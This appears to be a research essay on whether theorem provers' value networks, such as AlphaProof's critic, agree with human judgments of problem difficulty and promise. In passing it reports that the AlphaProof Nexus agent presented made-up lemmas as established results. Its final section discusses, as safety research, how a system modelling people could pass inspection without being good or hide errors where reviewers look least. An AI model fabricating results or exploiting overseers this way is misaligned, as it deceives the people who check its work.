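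Noise can also bias the matching. If two problems took the same amount of search in the measured runs, the one that people find harder probably had luckier runs, because such problems usually take more search. Over many runs, it would then need more search on average than its partner. A value network that tracks only this average would rank the pair as people do, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it estimates human difficulty. To prevent this, the experimenter can choose the pairs using half of the runs and check with the other half that the problems in each pair still need the same amount of search.

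### Rewriting the same theorem

A third design compares a theorem with equivalent versions of itself. Swapping the two sides of an equation can make a theorem much harder or easier for a prover, while making almost no difference to a person. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov et al., 2026) measured this effect in language models that write whole proofs.

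The miniF2F-rw collection has 5,726 statements and is built from the 488 problems in miniF2F. GPT-5.4 was asked for 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem, and a fifth of the rewrites were given new names for their variables and hypotheses. Rewrites were discarded if they made a problem needlessly complicated or too simple, or if they had no Lean proof of equivalence to the original. One of the original problems is to prove that exactly two positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. One rewrite changes the condition to (x + 2)² < 20 and moves the 2 in the conclusion from the right of the equals sign to the left.

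The table shows the share of problems that each prover solved within eight attempts, using either the original statement or one randomly chosen rewrite. Validation and test are the two halves of miniF2F.

| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewrite | Test, original | Test, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
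| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning first | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning first | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |

Every prover did worse on the rewrites. The drop was generally smaller for provers that write out their reasoning before the proof. DeepSeek-Prover's score dropped more on the validation half, which Olejniczak and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the wording of problems its developers used when choosing the model.

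These averages hide much larger changes in individual problems. DeepSeek-Prover failed all 64 attempts at the original version of some problems but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. No single success rate could plausibly produce both results, so the wording must have made the difference. DeepSeek-Prover also solved more of the test problems when it divided 64 attempts among eight rewrites of each problem (68.8%) than when it used all 64 on the original (66.8%).

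Olejniczak and colleagues didn't test critics. Provers that choose one tactic at a time are less affected by some changes of wording, because their input is the goal Lean displays, not the original statement. If Lean turns two statements into the same goal, such a prover treats them alike. But the critic still receives the goal as text, in which n + 1 and 1 + n are different.

To apply the test to a critic, the experimenter would use it to score every rewrite, measure how long each search takes, and subtract the theorem's average from both. The remaining differences are between rewrites of the same theorem, which humans find almost equally hard. If the value rises whenever a rewrite makes the search longer, it reflects something other than human difficulty.

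If rewriting a theorem changes its search cost a lot but barely changes the critic's scores, the scores don't track search cost closely. They still might not track human difficulty, because proof length barely changes either. A prover can often undo the rewrite with one or two tactics and then continue with the original proof, so an accurate estimate of the remaining steps should also stay nearly constant. Only comparisons between different theorems can separate such an estimate from human difficulty.

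Some equivalent versions are easier for people than others. A student may find (x + 2)² < 20 easier than the expanded form, since x + 2 can be at most 4. The experimenter should either have people rate a sample of the rewrites or use only the mildest changes, such as new variable names, reordered hypotheses and swapped sides.

Familiar wording is another possible influence on the scores. To choose promising rewrites, Olejniczak and colleagues calculate how surprising each one is to the prover's language model:

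surprise = −(1/l) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier text)

Here t₁ to tₗ are the tokens of the statement, and p is the probability the model gives to each. The same measure would show whether a critic rates familiar statements as easier. If it does, averaging its scores over several rewrites of a statement would better estimate what it has learned about the theorem itself.

### Comparing stages of training

Comparing versions of the same network from different stages of training could help identify the source of any agreement. AlphaProof's value head learns nothing from pretraining, so at that stage the experimenter can use only a linear probe. After the Mathlib stage and after reinforcement learning, the experimenter can also use the value estimates.

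If agreement with people comes mainly from human writing, a probe should already predict human difficulty well after pretraining, and later training should add little. If it comes from experience of search, the value estimates should agree with people more closely after reinforcement learning than after the Mathlib stage. But that increase could also come from the network's improvement at mathematics during reinforcement learning.

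The experimenter would have to measure search cost again at each stage, since later versions of the prover find proofs with fewer simulations. The experimenter could then correlate each version's root values with its own search costs and with those of the other versions. The values should match a version's own costs best if they follow that version's search, and should match all versions' costs about equally well if they follow a stable property of the problems.

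AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the network on variants of a hard problem, would allow the same comparison on a single problem. The problem is as hard as before for contestants, so if its root value shifts towards "easy", the value is following the prover's ability. (A student who had practised on the same variants would find the problem easier too, so the comparison should be with people who haven't.)

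A prover that learned without human proofs, such as TacticZero, can serve as a control. If its scores match human difficulty ratings as closely as those of a prover trained on human proofs, after controlling for how much search each problem needs, then human proofs are unlikely to explain the agreement. The comparison would be imperfect because TacticZero works in HOL4, which has its own library and tactics, so someone would have to restate the rated problems there.

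Few groups could repeat AlphaProof's whole training. The Mathlib stage took about 10 TPU-days, but the main reinforcement learning took about 80,000. It would be more realistic to rerun the NanoProof pipeline that Kripner and Straka released and save the network at each stage.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected results if a critic's scores follow only the prover's search cost, only the mathematical difficulty that people and provers share, or human judgments learned from text. A real critic may well combine them.

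| Test | Search cost only | Shared mathematical difficulty | Human judgments from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with human difficulty | About zero | Zero or modest | Clearly positive |
| Equal-cost pairs: problem harder for people gets the harder score | About half the time | Half the time or somewhat more | Most of the time |
| Equal-difficulty pairs: costlier problem gets the harder score | Nearly always | More than half the time | About half the time |
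| Rewrites | Scores change with cost | Scores stay stable | Scores stay stable |
| Stages of training | Scores match the current version's costs best | Agreement with people grows as the prover improves | Probe works straight after pretraining |
| Control without human proofs or text | Agrees with people only as far as cost does | Agrees about as well | Agrees much less |

Search cost and shared difficulty are the hardest explanations to separate, because their predictions for the partial correlation and both kinds of pairs differ only in degree. Rewrites distinguish them most clearly. Equal-cost pairs and the control are more useful for identifying the influence of human text.

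These predictions assume an accurate measure of search cost.

### Critics that researchers can run today

Several trained critics are available, although none of those in the table estimates the probability of finding a proof.

| System | What the score means | What is public | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Ranks goals by progress | Weights of the critic and the policy | No common scale across theorems |
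| NanoProof | Remaining steps | Weights, training data and pipeline | Solves only about half of miniF2F |
| Reaper-1 | Remaining search actions | Weights and search framework | One action may contain several proof steps |
| LeanProgress | Remaining steps | Code for data generation and training | Separate from the policy that it guides |
| AlphaProof | Remaining steps | Benchmark statements only | Outsiders can't obtain its scores |

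InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic is the easiest to try because InternLM provides the 1.8-billion-parameter model with a short program that scores a goal. The program presents the goal as an answer to the question "Which state is closer to 'no goals'?" and returns a number. InternLM has also released the 7-billion-parameter policy needed to measure search cost. Rewrites are a fairer test of this critic than a correlation across problems.

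For Reaper-1, the experimenter should keep the separate program that retrieves relevant library theorems unchanged between runs, since a better retriever could reduce the amount of search needed without any change to the critic.

George and colleagues have built LeanProgress into a Lean tactic that displays the predicted number of remaining steps. Its predictions may be less reliable at the root than they are overall, because there are no earlier tactics to base them on. With only the goal as input, its average error was 1.5 steps for proofs of up to five steps and 8.5 for proofs of more than twenty. Replacing its language model with Qwen 2.5 Coder raised overall accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so a newer model might make a better critic.

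Provability critics are harder to find. *LeanTree* (2025) reports that nobody outside the original research group had reproduced or built on Lample and colleagues' HyperTree Proof Search in open source, mainly for lack of suitable tools and datasets. Developers have also had less reason to train critics. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that newer open provers sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model.

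The rewrite test would make a good first experiment, because miniF2F-rw is public and scoring each of its 5,726 statements takes one pass through the critic. Measuring how hard the statements are for a prover takes much longer. Olejniczak and colleagues needed four to five GPU-days to generate 64 attempts per statement with one whole-proof prover, plus about four CPU-days to check them in Lean. Repeated tree searches would probably take more compute, so it would make sense to start with a few hundred statements from theorems the chosen prover can already solve.

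## Do prover and mathematician prefer the same intermediate goals?

Contest results and most difficulty ratings apply to whole problems, but a search spends nearly all its time on goals inside a proof. A mathematician judges these goals by their difficulty and also by their promise, meaning how likely it seems that working on a goal will lead to a proof of the theorem. They may therefore prefer a very hard goal that is the key lemma to an easy one with no promise.

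Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, described both considerations in the discussion that followed Wieser's announcement of AlphaProof's results. Morrison wrote that researchers often come across a smaller statement that looks plausibly true and would probably help with a bigger problem, but they aren't sure of either. A prover that sometimes confirmed such statements would be very useful, even if nobody could read its proofs. The mathematician would judge whether the statement helps, and the prover would only have to determine whether it is true.

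### Five candidate lemmas

The second problem of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaProof solved, illustrates the difference. Suppose a and b are positive integers and gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) has the same value g for every n from some N onwards. The main task is to prove that a = b = 1. A prover could start by introducing any of the five claims below. It would then have two goals left, proving the claim and finishing the theorem with the claim as an extra hypothesis. The tactic counts are invented, and the last column gives the number of tactics in the longest branch, plus one for the tactic that introduces the claim.

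| Claim | Tactics to prove it | Tactics to finish the theorem with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab + 1 divides g | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| g divides 2·gcd(a, b) | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| a = b | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| g ≤ aᴺ + b | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| g = 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The first four claims are true, and a perfect remaining-steps critic could produce numbers like these for them. The claim about ab + 1 is the key lemma. The claim that g ≤ aᴺ + b is obvious, because g divides aᴺ + b, and it brings the proof no closer. Scored on its own, the obvious claim looks much better than the key lemma, with 2 tactics against 14. The totals favor the key lemma, but only by 15 to 16, because a useless lemma adds a single tactic to the longest branch. AlphaProof's Q values for the two therefore differ by about 1%. Multiplying probabilities gives an equally small penalty. If the prover has a 99% chance of proving the obvious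 claim, the detour lowers the value of the theorem by 1%.

The last claim is false. In the simplest case, a = b = 1, both numbers are 2 for every n, so g is 2. Anyone who tries this case will reject the claim. A critic like AlphaProof's scores the text without trying any cases, and its training includes only goals that have proofs. Since many short goals about a gcd being 1 have short proofs, it could easily predict a three-tactic proof here. The other half, which assumes the claim, may be easy to prove, because the false claim contradicts the other hypotheses and anything follows from a contradiction. The total of 9 would then be better than that of every true claim in the table.

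A critic that also learns from failed searches should give low scores to many false goals, but also to true goals that the policy can't prove, which may include the key lemma. A mathematician drops a claim that is probably false but may spend a week on one that is probably true and hard. AlphaProof Nexus partly addresses this problem outside the value network. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that when its language model submits a lemma, AlphaProof can return a disproof, which then goes into the language model's next prompt.

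### Balanced splits and key lemmas

AlphaProof's return favours even splits, but key lemmas often divide the work unevenly. In *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, Chen (2024) calls proving divisibility by ab + 1 the "key" step, which takes the bulk of the work, and describes the rest as bookkeeping.

Splitting a goal into a key lemma that takes 21 tactics to prove and a conclusion that takes 3 gives a Q of 0.82, while splitting it into two subgoals that take 12 tactics each gives 0.90. A mathematician might well prefer the uneven split, because proving the lemma would nearly solve the problem. Nobody seems to have asked mathematicians whether they like even splits for their own sake.

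An uneven split can also be worthless. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated proof sketches for a sample of problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in a slightly different form, even when prompted not to. This does not raise AlphaProof's return, because the restated theorem needs as many tactics as before and the restatement adds one more.

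The language models that rated the sketches had nevertheless put them at the top. Several top sketches also relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results and had in fact made up. These raters have read far more human mathematics than AlphaProof's critic has, so exposure to human writing doesn't guarantee good judgment of promise. (The sample contained only failures, though, and for some of those problems there may have been no better sketch to prefer.)

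AlphaProof works first on the subgoal it rates hardest, much as people check the doubtful part of a plan before doing the routine work. (Hubert and colleagues at one point describe this subgoal as the one with the largest V, but V is negative, and their formula selects the smallest.) The rule helps only if the critic rates the doubtful part hardest. In the example with the false claim g = 1, the critic predicts 3 tactics for the claim and 8 for the rest of the proof, so the search leans towards the rest. A person would check the claim first, but the search may prove the rest from the contradictory hypotheses before concentrating on the claim, which can't be proved.

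AlphaProof comes closer to human strategy in its test-time reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues credit George Pólya, author of *How to Solve It*, with inspiring the idea of working towards a hard problem through related and often simpler ones. A language model generates these related problems using examples drawn from a set of 791, which illustrate strategies such as simplifying, generalizing, proposing a lemma and looking for an analogy. The most promising variants become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds.

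One sign of promise in this process is that the text of a variant closely resembles the original problem. Human analogies can be much less literal. Chen traces the idea of using ab + 1 to a technique from Problem 4 of the 2005 IMO, which concerns the numbers 2ⁿ + 3ⁿ + 6ⁿ − 1. The two statements have few symbols in common, but in both the trick is to ask what would happen if n were −1. In the 2005 problem the expression becomes 0. In the 2024 problem the two numbers become

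1/a + b = (ab + 1)/a and 1/b + a = (ab + 1)/b

and ab + 1 appears in both. The exponent can't actually be −1, but by a theorem of Euler some large exponents behave like −1 when one divides by ab + 1.

Experimenting with small exponents is unlikely to suggest this. Chen recommends a = 18 and b = 9 as a test for candidate ideas. The sequence of greatest common divisors then starts 27, 9, 9, 9 and seems to stay constant. But ab + 1 is 163, a prime, and the first exponent that behaves like −1 is 161, where the greatest common divisor is a multiple of 163.

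### The order of steps in AlphaProof's proof

AlphaProof's finished proof of this problem uses the same key lemma, but in a surprising order. It first proves that if ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1, and only then proves that ab + 1 divides g. A person might not work out the consequences of a divisibility claim before knowing that the claim holds. The human-written proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2* establishes the divisibility first. *Imo2024P2*, an entry in a catalogue of formalized problems, lists that proof's author as Joseph Myers, who was one of the two judges who gave AlphaProof's solution full marks.

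Not all human solutions follow Myers's order, however. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) contains three solutions to this problem. One derives a = b = 1 directly from the divisibility. The other two begin by proving that g is either gcd(a, b) or twice that, which leaves so few possibilities that divisibility by ab + 1, or by its prime factors, soon completes the proof. These two also prepare the ending before proving the main claim. Mathematicians also often begin with "it is enough to show that", which confirms that a claim would be useful before they try to prove it.

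AlphaProof's order may also have a mundane cause. Lean's `suffices` tactic introduces a claim and lists the goal of using it before the goal of proving it. In the discussion under Wieser's announcement, Jireh Loreaux noted that AlphaProof's IMO proofs use this tactic often. Kevin Lacker guessed that the system leaves tactics in the order the search found them, whereas a person would rearrange them for the reader.

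Even if Lacker is right, the written proof doesn't show which half the search worked on first. A Lean script finishes one branch before starting the next, but the search can switch between them at every simulation. Under AlphaProof's rule, the search should have started with whichever half the critic rated harder. If the critic rated the divisibility harder, as Chen did, the search should have started with the half that comes second in the script.

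Floris van Doorn pointed out a stranger step at the start of the proof, an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, before the proof introduces any variables. The theorem doesn't mention this number, so the base case is the original problem and the induction step repeats its own hypothesis. Like the useless lemma in the table, the induction achieves nothing, adds one tactic to the longest branch and lowers Q by about 1%. AlphaProof stops at the first proof it finds, so nothing later removes the wasted step. The value network may not have rated this induction highly, since the policy could have given it a high enough probability to outweigh such a small penalty.

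The same uncertainty applies to the key lemma. The critic may have rated it highly, or it may have rated it poorly while the exploration term kept returning the search to it. The finished proof also omits every goal that scored well but did not lead to a proof. By the time AlphaProof found the proof, two to three days of training on variants of the problem had changed its network, so the choice of steps may be weak evidence of what the general-purpose critic prefers. To find out what the critic preferred, one would need its scores for the alternatives at the same point in the search.

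### Records of what people chose

Published formal proofs are the most plentiful source of human choices. Each step is one that somebody kept, and a prover's policy can generate alternatives to compare it with. But a finished proof leaves out the lemmas its author tried and abandoned, and the author may have tidied the rest. The alternatives also come from a program, so a value network might pick out the human step by its style.

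The lemmas in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* have a similar limitation. Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov extracted 1,329 of them from finished proofs of 13 IMO problems, partly by a systematic method and partly by their own judgment. Every lemma is true and was useful in at least one proof, so there are no false or pointless ones for comparison. More than half of the lemmas come from two of the problems. One of the simpler lemmas states that p/(p − 1) ≤ 4/3 for every natural number p above 4. The lemma doesn't indicate which theorem needs it, so raters could judge its promise only if they also saw the theorem.

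The collection is better suited to testing estimates of difficulty. For example, the original proof of part of a 1997 problem has four intermediate results. The dataset includes versions that let the prover assume one, two, three or all four of these results, while the conclusion stays the same. Each added result shortens the proof, so a critic that estimates the remaining steps should give a lower estimate each time. This test would need no human ratings, but it would not measure how well the critic estimates promise.

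Recordings of people at work would also capture the goals they abandoned. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) followed eight experts through four tasks in F\* and Verus, two languages for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. The recordings contain more than 18,000 events (including edits, calls to the verifier and pauses), an average of over 560 per expert per task. In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues observed 30 people doing their everyday work in the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

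If someone works on a lemma for an hour and then deletes it, the lemma probably looked promising at the time, even though it isn't in the finished proof. But the recordings would need careful interpretation. People sometimes start with the easiest goal to get it out of the way, and they may abandon a good lemma because of an obscure error message. Asking them to explain each choice of goal as they make it would remove some of this ambiguity.

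### Measuring pairwise agreement

The most direct method is to show mathematicians a theorem and two intermediate goals, and ask which goal they would rather work on. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the critic orders as people do, with a tie counting as half:

agreement = (pairs in the same order + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

Suppose mathematicians who know the solution rank the five claims about g in the table's order, with ab + 1 first and g = 1 last. Using the totals, the critic orders four of the ten pairs as they do and ties on one. Counting the tie as half, the agreement is 0.45. The critic reverses all four pairs that include the false claim, and without that claim the agreement would be 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. If an experimenter instead used the critic's scores for the claims alone, which ignore the rest of the proof, the agreement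 on all ten pairs would be 0.30. Researchers therefore have to state which score they use and report false goals separately.

Suppose that other mathematicians rank the claims before seeing a solution. The claim that g divides 2·gcd(a, b) might come first, because it follows from routine manipulation of neighbouring terms. They might put a = b second, since the problem is symmetric, and ab + 1 only third. Their ranking agrees with the earlier one on eight of the ten pairs, but the critic's agreement with the human ranking falls from 0.45 to 0.25.

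Labels from finished proofs would give different results again. These labels would rank the claims a proof uses above those it doesn't. The official solution that needs only ab + 1 gives four pairs, and the critic orders three of them correctly, for an agreement of 0.75. An official solution that also uses the claim about 2·gcd(a, b) gives six pairs and an agreement of 0.58, even though the critic's scores are the same. A finished proof shows what worked for one author, but other claims may have looked better to that author before the proof was found. To measure promise, experimenters have to collect ratings before the raters know a proof.

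One theorem is far too little evidence to tell whether the prover and the mathematician prefer the same goals. About 12% of random orderings of five goals agree with a given ranking on at least eight of the ten pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Each theorem should therefore count as a single observation. With 100 theorems, chance alone would seldom move the average proportion of pairs in agreement more than 0.04 from 0.5.

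Li and colleagues were surely right that expert ratings would cost too much for training HunyuanProver's critic. Their project generated more than 20 million tactic-level examples, and rating each for one minute would take over 330,000 hours. Testing whether a prover and mathematicians prefer the same goals would take about 100 hours of mathematicians' time. This assumes 100 theorems with five goals each, with three raters comparing every pair of goals within a theorem and spending two minutes on each comparison.

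## What agreement would show about knowledge of human minds

Some AI safety researchers have hoped to build powerful systems that work only in formal subjects such as mathematics and contain no model of people, which should make them less able to deceive anyone. A theorem prover looks like a natural candidate, so it could be a problem for this plan if a prover's value network had learned human judgments of difficulty. The seriousness of the problem would depend on how much those judgments reflect people's minds.

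### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant argued for this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" broadly, to cover models of what people want and attempts to imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system has no information about people. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the system has no information about people, a plan that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that passes inspection without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of knowledge.

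Bugs are another concern. A faulty system is more dangerous if it can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Accidentally reversing the sign of a system's objective would also probably do more harm if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles.

Theorem proving is one of their examples of a task that doesn't depend on people. The worry about inspection is also weaker there, because Lean's kernel checks the proof, and how persuasive the proof seems doesn't affect the result. People still have to judge whether the Lean statement means what they intended.

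*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of the plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

### Objections to the plan

Hubinger himself raises several problems. While solving its permitted problems, the model might create other models that reason about the outside world. STEM AI also couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about people. It could therefore speed up technology, including AI, without making AI any safer.

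*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which Garrabrant defended the idea of keeping AI systems from learning about people against Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat more capable than people would be safer if it had never learned about them. He did not extend this to a far more capable system with its own goals, which might seek resources and could then learn about people very quickly. He also expected that a system could learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it could discover it from scratch.

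By then Garrabrant's reasons had shifted towards oversight. He thought that inspectors might learn to distinguish a network reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. Distinguishing harmless reasoning about people from attempts to manipulate them seemed much harder, so he preferred to exclude both. This rule is hard to apply to difficulty, because a network that represents "this goal needs an unexpected step" is reasoning about mathematics, but the same activations may predict very well what people find hard.

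In a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, one commenter called OpenAI's work on a Lean theorem prover very harmful and asked the company to stop. Another found this strange and cited STEM AI and *Thoughts on Human Models* as reasons to prefer such work to most other research on AI capabilities. One reply was that proofs and programs correspond exactly, by the Curry–Howard correspondence, so a system that solves mathematical problems may not be far from one that writes AI programs. That objection applies even to a prover with no information about people.

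Events since then have favoured Shah's view of what is easier to build. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the company's model reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a research paper that AI generated without human intervention. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and we can find out whether they contain information about people by asking them, without analysing a critic. It is less clear whether small provers trained mostly on formal proofs contain such information.

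### From agreement to a model of people

An argument that such a prover has a model of people would need four premises:

1. The critic's scores agree with human difficulty.
2. The agreement remains after one accounts for search cost.
3. The best explanation for the remaining agreement is that the network inherited human judgments.
4. Inherited judgments of difficulty amount to a model of people.

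Nobody has published the measurements that would establish the first two. Solve rates suggest that scores and ratings would agree somewhat across a wide range of problems, but less well among problems of similar difficulty. It also matters whether the scores match how hard a problem is for people to solve or how hard its solution is to write in Lean, a distinction made by a commenter in the 2022 discussion. The proof language alone might explain agreement with Lean programmers, but not with contestants who have never used Lean.

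If some agreement survived a controlled test, the mathematics itself would still be a strong alternative explanation to inheritance. Chess provides a clear example of a measure that predicts human difficulty without any information about people. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

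For each position they calculated the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. The calculation uses only the rules of chess, yet an increase of 0.2 in β raised the blunder rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points in the player's strength, which is an enormous difference in skill. A simple formula roughly fits the results:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With a β of 0.5, the formula gives blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. With a β of 0.9, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

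The only fact about people in this formula is c, and changing it never changes the order of the positions. A program could therefore rank positions by difficulty exactly as the formula does without any information about how good people are at chess. Likewise, a critic's scores could have a high rank correlation with human difficulty even if the critic has no information about how good people are at proving theorems.

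McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations, which supports the same point. These concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, which suggests that the game largely determines what a network learns. But AlphaZero didn't follow the history of human opening play, so it learned some of the same concepts in a different way.

Agreement that survives the controls may be only weak evidence that a critic has inherited human judgments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts with a 30% probability that it has. The researcher expects agreement to survive with probability 0.9 if the critic has inherited human judgments, and still with probability 0.6 if it hasn't, because no measure of search cost removes all the shared mathematics. Finding that the agreement survives multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises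 the probability from 30% to only 39%.

Comparing the prover with a copy trained without human prose would be more informative. If a large fall in agreement with humans had a probability of 0.8 with inheritance and 0.2 without it, observing one would raise the probability of inheritance from 39% to 72%. The 0.2 allows for the copy agreeing less because it is worse at mathematics.

### How much a difficulty score contains

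Even if we knew that a critic had inherited its scores from people, it might contain very little information about them. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant suggested that inspectors might look for something like mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An audience member proposed counting only the information that remains once the relevant background facts are known. For a prover, those facts would be the mathematics.

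If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r between them corresponds to

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits of information per problem, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The best probe in Lugoloobi and Russell's experiments had a correlation of 0.88 with contest difficulty, which gives about 1.1 bits. A partial correlation of 0.3, after controlling for search cost, gives 0.07 bits. By comparison, predicting which of 16 equally common wrong answers a student will give takes 4 bits.

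These figures describe only what the agreement reveals, and the network may contain much more information about people. AlphaProof's encoder learned from human writing, so it could hold such information even if the value head used none of it and its scores matched nobody's ratings. Disagreement would therefore be poor evidence that a prover has no model of human minds.

Garrabrant doubted that mutual information was quite the right concept, and thought researchers would need a logical version that doesn't exist yet. Mutual information is defined using standard probability theory, which gives every theorem a probability of 1 and so can't describe how hard a theorem is to prove.

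Proof search also does little to teach a network how people think. A human chess player may choose a line because a particular opponent is likely to go wrong in it. AlphaZero doesn't, because it is trained, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, to evaluate positions accurately on the assumption of optimal play. A prover has no opponent, and no reader to persuade. During reinforcement learning, information about people can increase its reward only by helping it find proofs.

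Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition might cover inherited difficulty judgments, which imitate one aspect of human thought. But the dangers the two researchers describe depend on a system predicting what people will believe, overlook or do. Difficulty estimates come closest to this in informal proofs that people check by reading, where a system with good estimates of what reviewers find hard could hide an error in the passage they are least likely to follow. In Lean, the kernel would reject the error wherever it was.

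### Better evidence of knowledge about people

Typical mistakes would be more informative than difficulty ratings. Students often write

(a + b)² = a² + b²

but hardly any write

(a + b)² = a² + 3ab + b²

Both equations fail when a and b are 1. If a critic scored the common mistake as easier to prove than the rare one, it would resemble people in a way that the truth of the equations couldn't explain. But this wouldn't show that the critic knows people make the common mistake, because it might be making the same mistake itself. A network could overextend the correct rule (ab)² = a²b² to sums, just as students do.

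Stronger evidence would come from a network that scores the false equation as unprovable while its activations indicate that people tend to believe it. An experimenter could look for this by training a probe on these activations to predict how often students make each mistake in algebra, then testing it on mistakes in number theory. The probe would have to do better than a simple measure of how closely each false statement resembles a true one.

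Differences between novices and experts offer another test. Suppose novices have an ability of 0 and experts an ability of 2 on the scale used in item response theory. If a problem has a difficulty of 1 and nobody can guess the answer, about 27% of novices and 73% of experts should solve it. If 27% of novices but only 40% of experts solved it, a single difficulty value could not explain both results. Perhaps the problem resembles a famous one, and the experts try the standard method for that problem, which novices don't know and which fails here.

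Anderson and colleagues found such reversals in chess. In several of the most common positions in their amateur data, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they show, the player had a forced win and couldn't gain anything by giving it up, so the blunders weren't deliberate gambles.

For a mathematical version of this test, the experimenter would collect success rates from novices and experts and predict the gap between them from features such as proof length, subject and the need for an unusual step. If a probe of the network could predict the part of the gap that these features don't explain, and do so on new problems, the network would contain information about what experts have learned or how they approach problems, though some of it might be about school curricula rather than minds. The value output alone can't pass this test, because the network receives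 no description of the reader and so gives the same score for novices and experts.

Predicting how an individual will react is even closer to what worried Kumar and Garrabrant. An experimenter could show a system one student's failed attempt and ask which of two hints would help that student more. This test can't be run on a critic that accepts only a Lean goal.

### Uses for estimates that match people's

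The practical benefits of agreement are modest and don't depend on whether the critic has a model of people. One is deciding which lemmas a prover should hand to a mathematician. In an invented example, three lemmas remain:

| Lemma | Prover's time | Mathematician's time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| B | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| C | 40 hours | 60 hours |

The prover should keep A and hand over B. This choice requires estimates of both search effort and human difficulty, because the first can't distinguish B from C and the second doesn't show how much time the prover would save. If the two estimates always ranked lemmas identically, dividing the work by difficulty would gain little. The most useful arrangement may therefore be a value head that estimates the prover's search effort and a separate probe that predicts human difficulty.

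Choosing hints for students depends more directly on agreement. A tutoring program could add each hint to the goal as a hypothesis and pick the one that lowers the estimated difficulty most. For the second problem of the 2020 IMO, a hint giving the weighted AM-GM inequality would shorten AlphaProof's proof from two tactics to one. The critic's estimate would then imply that the student was almost finished, although many contestants probably got that far and then got stuck. A tutor that relied on this estimate would offer no help with the comparisons that `nlinarith` does automatically.

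Reviewers would have the same problem if they used the scores to decide which parts of a long Lean proof to read closely. Since the kernel has already checked the logic, they read mainly to understand the argument, and a step the critic rates as trivial may contain the main idea. In an unfinished proof, a low provability estimate could lead them to doubt a true lemma only because the policy can't prove it. Before showing reviewers the scores, developers could measure the critic's pairwise agreement with a few reviewers.
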